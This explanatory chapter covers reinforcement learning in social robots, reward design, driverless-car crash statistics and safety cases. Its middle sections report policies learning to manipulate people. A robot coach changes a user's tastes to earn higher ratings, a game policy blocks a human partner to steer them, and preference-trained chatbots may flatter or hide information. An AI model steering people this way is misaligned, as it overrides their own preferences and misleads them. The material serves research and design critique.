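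Designers use reinforcement learning in such robots because people differ too much for hand-written rules. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2020) surveys experiments with physical robots and real users. Some robots receive reward for keeping an internal state in balance, and others for how well the robot or the user performs a task. In most of the studies, people take part in the training, usually by giving the reward through explicit feedback or their reactions. Their feedback is unreliable because they praise more than they criticise and give less feedback as they get bored or tired. The same action can then receive less reward in the tenth session than in the first, so the robot lowers its estimate of the action's value even though the action is as good as before.

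### A robot that chooses stories

Few field studies have enough participants to compare methods. *StretchBot* (2026), which tested an adaptive stretching coach against a scripted one, had three participants. *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children with Autism* (2019) describes a robot that spent a month in the homes of 17 children and used reinforcement learning to set the difficulty of exercises and the kind of feedback. The paper concludes that the approach is feasible and effective.

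A larger trial from the same year compared a learned policy with a fixed one. In *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, Park, Grover and colleagues (2019) put a storytelling robot into three schools near Boston for three months. The children were 4 to 6 years old and learning English or growing up bilingual. Once a week the robot told a child a story, asked questions about it, and then listened as the child retold it.

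The policy chose the storybook. It observed how the child answered questions and how animated the child's face was, which gave 20 possible states. It had six kinds of sentence to choose from, with familiar or new words and with grammar below, at or above the child's level. Q-learning adjusted a separate table of 120 values for each child. The reward had two equal parts:

$$r = 0.5 \times \text{engagement} + 0.5 \times \text{learning}$$

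Engagement rose with facial animation and fell when the child did not answer. Learning depended on which phrases from the story the child used when retelling it.

Park and colleagues then tested the children on 25 uncommon words from the stories, with four pictures to choose from for each word. Guessing gives an error rate of 75 per cent.

| Group | Children | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
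| Robot with a learned policy | 22 | 74% | 51% |
| Robot with a fixed curriculum | 22 (two left) | 75% | 61% |
| No robot | 23 | 79% | 75% |

The children with the learned policy knew about two and a half more words than those with the fixed curriculum. This is a real benefit, but it is less clear that reinforcement learning produced it. After eight sessions the policies had not settled, and the robot had tried each combination of state and sentence type fewer than four times on average. The robot also kept a list of the words each child knew and updated it after every retelling. A simple rule that always picked a book slightly above the child's level might have done as well, but the study did not test one.

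Because the reward is a proxy, it could also lead a policy to prefer exciting stories that teach less. For example, if a calm child answers a question and then repeats a new word in a sentence with demanding grammar, the robot earns 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 100 = 62.5. If an excited child answers and then repeats a new word in a simple sentence, the robot earns 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75. The test results suggest that such a preference did not develop on a damaging scale in three months.

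### Three rewards in a shopping mall

The choice of reward matters even when the robot decides very little. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) placed a 28-centimetre talking robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days, where it gave directions and chatted in more than 1,400 encounters. The policy chose only among six speaking styles, which combined slow, normal or fast speech with brief or detailed wording.

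The researchers used a *multi-armed bandit*, a form of learning that treats every encounter as complete in itself and ignores later consequences. For each style $a$, the robot kept two counts, which began at 1 and which it updated after every encounter with a reward $r$ of 1 or 0:

$$\alpha_a \leftarrow \alpha_a + r, \qquad \beta_a \leftarrow \beta_a + (1 - r)$$

Before each encounter, the robot drew a random success rate for each style from a distribution based on that style's past successes and attempts, then used the style with the highest draw. A style with four successes in five attempts has an average draw of 5/7, or 0.71, and one with two successes in five has an average of 0.43. Draws vary around these averages, so the second style sometimes gets the higher draw and the robot keeps testing it.

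Song and colleagues ran this procedure separately with three definitions of success, for 480 encounters each. The visitor had to rate the robot 6 or 7 out of 7 under one definition, the conversation had to end with a goodbye or thanks under another, and it had to last at least two turns under the third. Each definition led the robot to favour different styles.

A robot that learned from conversation length would therefore have ended up talking differently from one that learned from satisfaction, even in the same mall with the same software. The study does not show that learning improved the service. The researchers also ran the robot with randomly chosen styles, but mainly on holidays, when the visitors were different, so they did not consider the comparison fair.

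### Moving among pedestrians

A robot that shares a corridor with pedestrians typically earns reward for reaching its goal quickly and loses reward for collisions and coming too close to people. The usual definition of "too close" comes from studies of the distances people keep from one another. The intimate zone extends to 0.45 metres, the personal zone to 1.2 metres and the social zone to 3.6 metres. A more elaborate measure, *social work*, treats people as if forces pushed them towards their goals and away from one another, and adds up the forces between the robot and the people along its route.

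In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) checked 11 such measures against human opinion. They recorded 24 encounters between a wheeled robot and pedestrians in a laboratory, then asked 70 people to rate top-down animations of them. Distance to the nearest person, time spent in the intimate zone and time taken to reach the goal agreed best with the ratings. Social work did not match any single rating well. Total turning, the obvious measure of jerky movement, did not predict how smooth people found the robot.

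The researchers also sorted the encounters into two groups, once by the ratings and once by the measures. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the two groupings scored −0.04 when all 11 measures were used. The best combination, which had five measures, scored 0.54, but it was chosen from 2,047 combinations tried on the same 24 encounters, so some of its success is probably luck. The ratings also came from people watching animations, which is different from having a robot drive towards them.

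In *RESONATE*, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) tested eight robot controllers in eight situations, five times each, for a total of 320 runs. They asked the 30 participants, who had shared the room with the robot, about their experience. When a person and the robot passed each other in a corridor, participants tended to feel safer with controllers that kept a greater distance.

In a narrow turn, keeping a greater distance from people did not bring better ratings. The controller with the greatest average distance, 0.83 metres, scored 2.38 out of 5 overall. The highest-rated one scored 3.85 at 0.50 metres, and the one that came closest, at 0.36 metres, scored 2.70. The most distant controller stopped in the turn when a pedestrian appeared and reached its goal in only one of five runs. A policy rewarded mainly for distance could learn to do the same. With five runs per combination, most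 differences in the ratings were not statistically significant, but participants found the most distant controller significantly less natural than two of the others.

None of the eight controllers was a learned policy. The researchers had meant to include some, but found that most policies trained with social costs worked poorly outside simulation. One popular policy made only one decision every two seconds on the robot's computer, compared with 20 a second for the others. In two seconds the robot can travel 1.2 metres and a pedestrian 2 metres, and the room measured 4 by 5 metres.

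Distance also doesn't show who made the effort to avoid a collision, since the gap can be the same whether a robot swerves round a pedestrian or drives straight on until the pedestrian jumps aside. *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot* (2025) points out that existing measures miss how much each side does to avoid a conflict. A learning robot could therefore score well by teaching people to get out of its way. One remedy is to measure the people too, as *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) does by recording how quickly, directly and smoothly they move and asking them about discomfort and workload.

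### When changing the person pays

Suppose a robot coach sees the same person every day and can either encourage exercise or entertain. Its reward is the person's rating of the session. Encouraging exercise earns 0.6 every day and leaves the person's taste alone. Entertaining earns 0.5 on the first day, but the person comes to prefer it and rates it 1.0 every day after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are

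$$\text{encourage: } \frac{0.6}{1-0.9} = 6, \qquad \text{entertain: } 0.5 + 0.9 \times \frac{1.0}{1-0.9} = 9.5$$

The reward function does not include the person's taste, and nobody designed the robot to change it. Repeated updates pass the later high ratings back to the first entertaining session, just as they pass a crash penalty back to the decision not to brake. A learner that counted only the next rating would encourage exercise, which is rated 0.6, because the first entertaining session is rated only 0.5. With any discount factor above 0.2, entertaining is the better policy.

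The usual model of reinforcement learning cannot describe this properly, because its reward function never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add a variable $\theta$ for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The robot's action can change both the situation $s$ and the state of mind:

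$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The same session can then receive different rewards $R_\theta$ from the same person at different times. A robot that learns from ratings as they arrive maximises

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where the state of mind that judges each session may be one that the robot has produced.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the exercise example. Suppose the robot can make one permanent change to a person's preferences. If the average reward it can earn after the change is higher than the best average it can earn without it, a learner that plans far enough ahead will make the change. In the example, the average is 1.0 with the change and 0.6 without it.

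Planning less far ahead removes the incentive in this example, but it can lead to worse choices in others. Suppose entertaining earned 0.7 a day for a week, after which the person got bored and gave every session 0.2 from then on. A robot that looked one day ahead would choose to entertain, for a total of 4.6, while a far-sighted robot would choose to encourage, which earns 6. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about clickbait, which raises clicks today but reduces trust later. The mall robot cannot plan to change a visitor over several visits because its method ignores later encounters, but it can still learn a way of talking that gets a high rating in the current encounter.

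### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

A designer can look for this problem before training by drawing a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special symbols mark the robot's decision and its reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an *instrumental control incentive* as an incentive to influence something because doing so affects the reward. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that thing, to the reward. For the coach, the path runs from the choice of session to the person's taste and on to later ratings.

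Whatever the numbers, the incentive can exist only if there is such a path, but the path does not guarantee it. For example, if the person had rated entertainment 0.6 after the change, the total would have been 0.5 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.9, and the robot would have had no reason to change them.

Everitt and colleagues suggest cutting the path. In their example, a system recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The robot coach could likewise earn the rating that the person would have given on the first day. Entertaining would then earn 0.5 every time, for a total of 5, while encouraging exercise would earn 6, so the robot would encourage exercise. The path would return if the model learned from ratings that the robot had already influenced.

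Cutting the path removes the robot's incentive to change the person, but the robot may still do so as a side effect. The diagram also does not compare the strength of different incentives, and its accuracy depends on how well the designer knows which arrows belong in it. Cutting every path would remove a tutor's incentive to teach, which comes from the path from story to vocabulary to reward. The diagram shows which paths exist, but people have to decide which are legitimate.

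### What would have happened anyway

People's tastes also change without robots. Carroll and colleagues therefore define influence as a difference from the natural course of events. If $\xi^\theta$ is the sequence of a person's states of mind, a policy $\pi$ influences the person when

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is a policy that does nothing. Suppose that 50 of 100 people who use the coach come to prefer entertainment to exercise within three months, and that 20 of 100 similar people without it do too. The robot's influence is then 30 people in 100, not 50.

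The literacy trial has this design, though it measured vocabulary rather than preferences. Errors among children without a robot fell by 4 percentage points, so the robot probably caused most of the 23-point fall in the group with the learned policy. A trial of a coach or companion could measure preferences by asking both groups what they like doing, before and after.

"Doing nothing" is harder to define for a robot than for a drug. A silent robot in the living room may still change how a family spends its evenings, and a child without a robot may get a tablet instead. A comparison with doing nothing also detects good influence, such as a child coming to love reading, as well as bad.

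### Learned influence on human partners

Experiments confirm that a policy can learn to steer people without being shown how. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained policies to play a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook soup together. They trained the policies only on recordings of people playing with each other, then paired them with ten human players.

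In one task, a soup earned double if the human delivered it. The policy learned to put a plate on the counter beside the human and walk away, and in one example game the human dropped an onion to serve the soup. Nobody in the recordings had passed a plate this way on purpose, but some players had put down plates they did not want, and others had picked up plates that happened to be nearby. Q-learning combined these two behaviours because the value of a served soup passed back to the moment when a plate was within the partner's reach.

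In another task, soups made only of tomatoes earned double, but the human partner did not know this. The researchers added a network that estimated the partner's current strategy from recent moves. The policy learned to block the way to the onions until the partner turned to the tomatoes, and then return to its own work.

Hong and colleagues tested whether the extra reward came from the human changing behaviour or just from the policy cooking better. They paired each method with a scripted partner that always fetched onions. All the methods earned about the same with this partner, so the advantage with people came from how people reacted. Hong and colleagues also report that reward was much higher in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence, because the first soup takes time to cook and people may improve without help.

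The policy earned reward for soup, and the reward did not depend on whether the human minded being blocked. Hong and colleagues warn that the same skill does harm if the objective is wrong, citing recommender systems that waste people's time.

Similarly, *RILI* (Losey, 2022) describes a method that trains a robot with several partners so that it can predict and influence how a new partner will react. According to *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022), this influence needs no special programming because it follows from maximising reward. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the robot steers people into situations where their actions reveal their goals, even when they and the robot are competing.

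A developer could adapt the onion test to other robots by running a frozen policy twice, once with simulated people whose tastes it can change and once with simulated people whose tastes are fixed. The coach that entertains would earn 9.5 from a changeable person and 5 from a fixed one, while the coach that encourages exercise would earn 6 from both. A large gap between the two runs means the policy's reward depends on changing people. The test covers only the kinds of change that the developer simulates.

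### Whose preferences count

If the coach turns somebody who liked exercise into somebody who loves being entertained, that person may be sincerely satisfied. Whether the robot did well depends on whether we judge it by the person's old taste or the new one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding this and find a fault in each. The table applies them to the exercise example, assuming that the person's taste would not have changed without the robot and that encouragement earns only 0.2 once it has changed.

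| Whose taste judges the robot | What the robot does | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Entertains (9.5 against 6) | It can pay to change the person |
| The person's at the end | Entertains (10 against 6) | Even a robot that looks one session ahead gains by changing the person |
| The person's at the start | Encourages (6 against 5) | The person cannot change their mind |
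| The taste the person would have had without the robot | Encourages (6 against 5) | The robot cannot help the person improve on that taste |
| The person's at each moment, but the robot must leave the natural course unchanged | Encourages | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| The person's now, for the next session only | Encourages (0.6 against 0.5) | Quick influence can still pay, and the robot cannot plan |
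| One taste that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the pick | Somebody has to pick |
| Every taste the person could come to have | Either | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

Judging the coach by a person's initial preferences would poorly serve someone who at first preferred entertainment and later wanted to get fit, although it seems the safest choice. It can also make people unhappy. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

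Developers commonly train chatbots in a way that resembles judging by the final taste. They ask people to compare finished answers and train the model towards the ones they prefer. Carroll and colleagues argue that this can reward a model for winning the rater over, for instance by flattery or by hiding information. Social robots that speak through such models now inherit the effects of this training. The mall robot's words come from a model of OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and its own learned policy controls only speed and length. A test of the six speaking styles would therefore miss any habit of flattery that came from the language model.

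Designers of robots for children usually decide which preferences count. Park and colleagues' reward gave new words and grammar half the weight, whether or not the child liked them. Few parents would object to a robot that teaches vocabulary, but parents might disagree about one that shapes how a child handles anger or makes friends.

The last answer in the table allows a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no robot. If having no robot has a value of zero to both versions of the exerciser, both policies pass and the rule does not choose between them. Where the versions disagree more sharply, the rule may forbid every policy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a designer in that position should ask whether to build the system at all. They see some reason for hope, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

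Users can also make some of the choices directly. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) cites studies in which people accepted a robot more readily after choosing its voice, personality, gestures or level of difficulty. A robot coach could also ask which changes the person wants, such as enjoying exercise more, and which they would resent. The formal model leaves out these wishes because its reward functions score the robot's actions, not changes in the person's tastes. The person should answer before the first session, since later answers may reflect the robot's influence.

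## Crash rates and incidents from driverless cars

Most studies of social robots involve a few dozen people, but Waymo's taxis have driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, enough for an analyst to count crashes. To interpret the count, the analyst needs to know how often human drivers would have crashed on the same streets. This human benchmark serves as the comparison group, as the children without a robot did in the literacy trial.

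### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet has driven $n$ miles without a death, and that deaths occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The number of deaths then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and the chance of seeing none is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

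$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*, which also gives the limit of 0.15 per cent (3/2,000) for the lorry planner's 2,000 clean simulator runs.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It doesn't publish a separate count of deaths, so the table gives hypothetical clean records:

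| Miles without a death | Upper limit, deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 56.7 million | 5.3 |
| 220 million | 1.4 |
| 271.3 million | 1.1 |
| 545 million | 0.55 |

For comparison, the American rate in 2025 was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). A fleet exactly as dangerous as the national average would have about a 5 per cent chance of driving 271.3 million miles without a death, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would only just separate Waymo from the average driver. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives an early national estimate of 1.02. At that rate, Waymo would need about 294 million miles without a death to separate itself from the average driver to the same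 degree.

With one death, the 3 in the formula would become 4.74, and the fleet would need to drive about 431 million miles to show a rate below 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. The national rate also covers rural roads, motorways and lorries, so it is only a rough comparison for taxis on city streets.

### Waymo's published record

Less severe crashes are more common, so their rates can be estimated more precisely. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than the human benchmark for injuries of any kind, suspected serious injuries and airbag deployments. The largest reduction came from collisions between vehicles at junctions. Those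 that injured somebody were 96 per cent rarer (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent), and those that set off an airbag were 91 per cent rarer (76 to 98 per cent). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common than among human drivers, although the study could have missed a moderate increase in the rarest types.

Waymo's safety page extends the comparison to June 2026. It gives the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, from which the underlying counts follow:

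| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals in the last column come from the Poisson distribution. For the three serious crashes, the upper limit is the average $\mu$ at which a count of three or fewer would have a probability of only 2.5 per cent:

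$$e^{-\mu}\left(1 + \mu + \frac{\mu^2}{2} + \frac{\mu^3}{6}\right) = 0.025 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mu \approx 8.77$$

The matching lower limit is 0.62, at which three or more crashes would have a probability of 2.5 per cent. Compared with the 58 crashes expected of human drivers, the two limits give a reduction of between 85 and 99 per cent. Three crashes are enough to show a large difference because human drivers would have had many more.

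This calculation treats the 58 as exact. The random error in that figure is small because the benchmark is based on billions of miles of human driving, but the interval does not account for any flaw in how Waymo built the benchmark.

### How good is the human benchmark?

Waymo estimates human crash rates using crashes from police records and mileage from state data. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two vehicles. In the US in 2022, police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company that counts each of its own cars in a crash has to compare its rate with the second figure, because the first would make an average driver's crash rate look about 1.8 times the average.

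Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, requires operators of driverless cars to report even minor ones. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction from 82 to 74 per cent. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those rates are, if anything, too low.

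Missing police reports could also make Waymo look safer than it is. The company counts a serious injury only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case as unknown if it has not obtained the report by publication. The count is so small that three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95 to 90 per cent.

The choice of roads also affects the result. The benchmark leaves out motorways, where Waymo has driven few miles, and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. Human injury crash rates range from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The weighting is reasonable. The conclusion does not depend on it, because Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 is about a third of the Phoenix benchmark, the lowest of the five benchmarks. But the mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, and human crash rates are higher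 late at night. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow.

The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and old cars. It is the right comparison for estimating the effect of replacing an average driver with a driverless taxi, but it doesn't show that the taxi is safer than a careful driver. Waymo says nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so it cannot calculate their crash rate. It can partly account for the age of the cars. In a study of insurance claims by Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90 per cent lower than for recent models.

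*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo's taxis with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, who do the same job. At the time, Waymo had reported only about one million driverless pilot miles to the Californian regulator. At San Francisco's benchmark rate, human drivers would be expected to have 0.4 serious crashes over that distance, so the paper could compare only overall crash rates.

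Some Waymo taxis drive empty, so their crashes can injure fewer people. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes, so empty cars probably explain little of the drop in injury crashes.

Waymo chose the benchmark, supplied the mileage and carried out the analysis. Outsiders can check much of the work, because Waymo publishes its data and anybody can match the crashes to the reports it must file with NHTSA. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars and human drivers, without using company mileage. This method cannot produce a crash rate, because the mix would stay the same if every type of crash halved. Its results support the pattern in Waymo's, where junction and single-vehicle crashes fell more than crashes overall.

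Junction collisions make up 8 per cent of injury crashes in Waymo's own counts, compared with 39 per cent of the expected crashes. Rear-end collisions make up 48 per cent, compared with an expected 17 per cent. The table includes crashes regardless of fault and does not show whether the Waymo was the vehicle in front or behind. A search for remaining weaknesses would start with the 88 rear-end crashes and check whether the taxi had braked unexpectedly.

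### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, since children may be crossing the road. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that Atlanta's schools recorded six Waymo cars driving past such buses between May and November 2025. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after one such case. It reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

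In Austin, the school district documented 19 violations that autumn and asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had stopped and whether it planned a recall. Waymo kept operating, and in December it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. The recall did not take any cars off the road, because Waymo had already sent out the new software.

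In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on. The cars are designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a stopped car was in the school bus's way and moved it on. Waymo first recorded this on 22 September, identified the cause in October, and installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

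Waymo's explanation may not cover every case. Atlanta's count of violations starts in May, three months before the release that Waymo blames. Any violations before that release must have had another cause, unless the fault was older than Waymo believed.

The violations continued after the correction. Austin reported five more in November, according to *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025), although some of those cars may not have received the new software yet. By late January 2026, the Austin district had counted 23 violations and Atlanta nine, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

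One of the January cases had a different cause. According to the preliminary account in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children on 12 January. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, one of them following the Waymo. The Waymo had stopped correctly before it sent the question, so correcting its predictions about other road users could not have prevented this violation.

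The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, responded that the cars were safer than human drivers around school buses, and said human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per encounter for both, which a citywide yearly total does not provide. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports a further case in Austin on 25 March.

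On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the correction had worked. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Engadget, 2026) notes that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said every car had the correction. According to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026), Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can break the rule without being cited.

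### Faults that a crash rate can miss

No car hit anybody in these school-bus cases, so they added nothing to Waymo's crash count. The 95 per cent reduction in serious injuries would be the same if every taxi had stopped correctly. A crash rate averages over all driving, so even a consistent fault barely changes it if the situation is rare and usually ends without harm.

Such a fault can also affect a whole fleet, whereas a motorist who ignores stop arms is a danger only where they drive. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect. Its own monitoring detected the fault, and cameras on Austin's buses separately recorded violations. A fault involving a rule whose violations nobody was monitoring could last much longer.

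Another recall involved software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road (NHTSA, 2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news report, states that California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after cars entered sections closed for roadworks. This second-hand claim needs confirmation from the department. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so its published crash reductions would not address this concern.

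Individual crashes can raise questions that an average can't settle. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that by its own model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The model compares reactions in the same situation, so it doesn't test whether a careful driver would have approached more slowly with children and a crossing guard nearby. NHTSA is investigating the car's behaviour in school zones, among other things, in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

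In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, a critic of the industry's safety practices, asks what should make a company stop operating when there is proof that its cars are breaking a traffic law. He points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars during school hours. A low crash rate is a reason to keep the service running overall, but it is a poor reason to refuse a restriction limited to those hours.

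### Do old miles count after an update?

Waymo pools the miles driven under all its software releases, noting in its defence that researchers who study automatic emergency braking also pool systems from several manufacturers. Pooling is sound for estimating how the service has affected safety so far, but it doesn't measure the safety of the current release, which is what a passenger wants to know.

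Miles driven under older software are evidence about a new release only to the extent that the update left the car's behaviour unchanged. The school-bus fault shows how hard that is to judge. According to Waymo, the feature that avoids holding up priority vehicles had not caused this problem in earlier software, and did so only after a change to how the software predicts other road users. The fleet had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release, but none of those miles could have exposed the interaction between the feature and the new prediction software.

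Counting only a release's own miles leaves very little evidence. The faulty release was in wide use for about eight weeks, or roughly 16 million miles at the fleet's pace at the time. Over that distance:

- At the overall Waymo rate, the fleet would have about 11 injury crashes. A release that doubled the rate would have about 21, which analysts would probably notice.
- At the overall Waymo rate, it would have 0.2 serious crashes. A release that doubled that rate would most likely have none.
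- Without a single death, the rule of three would limit the death rate only to about 19 per 100 million miles, some 17 times the national average.

An analyst can compromise by giving old miles partial credit. If the new release has driven $n_{\text{new}}$ miles, older ones $n_{\text{old}}$, and nobody has died, the upper limit becomes

$$\frac{3}{n_{\text{new}} + w\, n_{\text{old}}}$$

where $w$ runs from 0 (old miles count for nothing) to 1 (they count in full). Suppose that 16 million of the 271.3 million miles belong to the current release. The limit is then 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles with $w = 1$, 2.1 with $w = 0.5$ and 19 with $w = 0$. The driving record cannot supply the value of $w$. That has to come from tests of what the update changed, which Waymo carries out before each release.

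Newer software drove most of the pooled miles, since almost four fifths of the 271.3 million date from after January 2025, when the peer-reviewed study ended. But the school-bus fault appeared and was corrected within that period, so even the recent miles come from releases with different faults.

### The whole service, not the learned policy

Waymo's crash rate measures the combined performance of its sensors, its maps, the Driver, the layer that checks the Driver's planned paths, remote workers, and the managers who decide where and in what weather the cars operate. Reinforcement learning shaped an undisclosed part of the Driver's behaviour. We cannot tell from the statistics how much each part contributed to a low crash rate or to a failure.

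On 12 January the software stopped the car and a person gave it the wrong answer. In other cases, a remote worker or the checking layer may correct a bad decision by the policy. The crash data would not show these corrections, so they could hide a poor policy, just as a run-time guard can. An analyst would need to know the checking layer's rejection rate and how often remote workers change what a car does, but Waymo's published crash data include neither figure. An engineer who moved the same policy to a car with different sensors and no remote staff could not assume it would have Waymo's crash rate.

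## Putting the evidence together in a safety case

A company has to decide whether to release new driving software before that software has driven any real miles. By then the company may have proofs about the network, millions of simulated journeys and the crash record of older releases, but none of these is enough on its own. Engineers in hazardous industries combine such evidence in a *safety case*. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

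### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts from a *claim*, a statement that could turn out to be false. *Evidence*, such as a proof or test results, supports the claim, the *argument* explains why it does, and the *assumptions* are what the argument takes for granted. A *defeater* is a doubt that would break the case if it were correct. A crash would refute the claim, a bug in the simulator would discredit the evidence, and an icy road would break the argument if the proof covered only roads with normal grip.

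Suppose engineers want to claim that a car with a frozen braking policy always stops in time when it comes up behind a stationary vehicle at 20 metres per second. The brakes slow the car at between 5 and 7 metres per second squared, and the policy acts once a second. The engineers might divide the claim like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence that can carry it | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| From 80 metres away, the sensors measure the gap to within 2 metres | Test drives with a separate distance measurement | Vehicles unlike any in the test drives |
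| At 20 metres per second, the policy brakes fully at any measured gap of 65 metres or less | Formal verification of the network | Whether the car keeps braking afterwards |
| The car then stops short of the vehicle | Reachability analysis | Ice, worn tyres and anything else outside the model |
| A guard corrects the policy if it brakes too little | A proof about the guard, plus tests with a deliberately bad policy | The guard uses the same sensors |
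| The policy reacts to the gap and not to something that usually goes with it | Interventions, such as switching off the other vehicle's lights | Correlations that nobody thought of |
| Crashes are rare in varied traffic | Random simulator runs and a search for failures | Differences between simulated and real traffic |
| The assumptions still hold in use | Logs of braking strength and guard interventions | The log shows a problem only after a car has met it |

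The 65 metres consist of 40 to stop with the weakest brakes, 20 travelled between two decisions, 2 for sensor error and 3 in reserve.

The safety case depends heavily on the sensors, because the proofs and any simulator that gives the policy exact positions assume the sensors work correctly. The test drives in the first row therefore deserve more effort than another proof.

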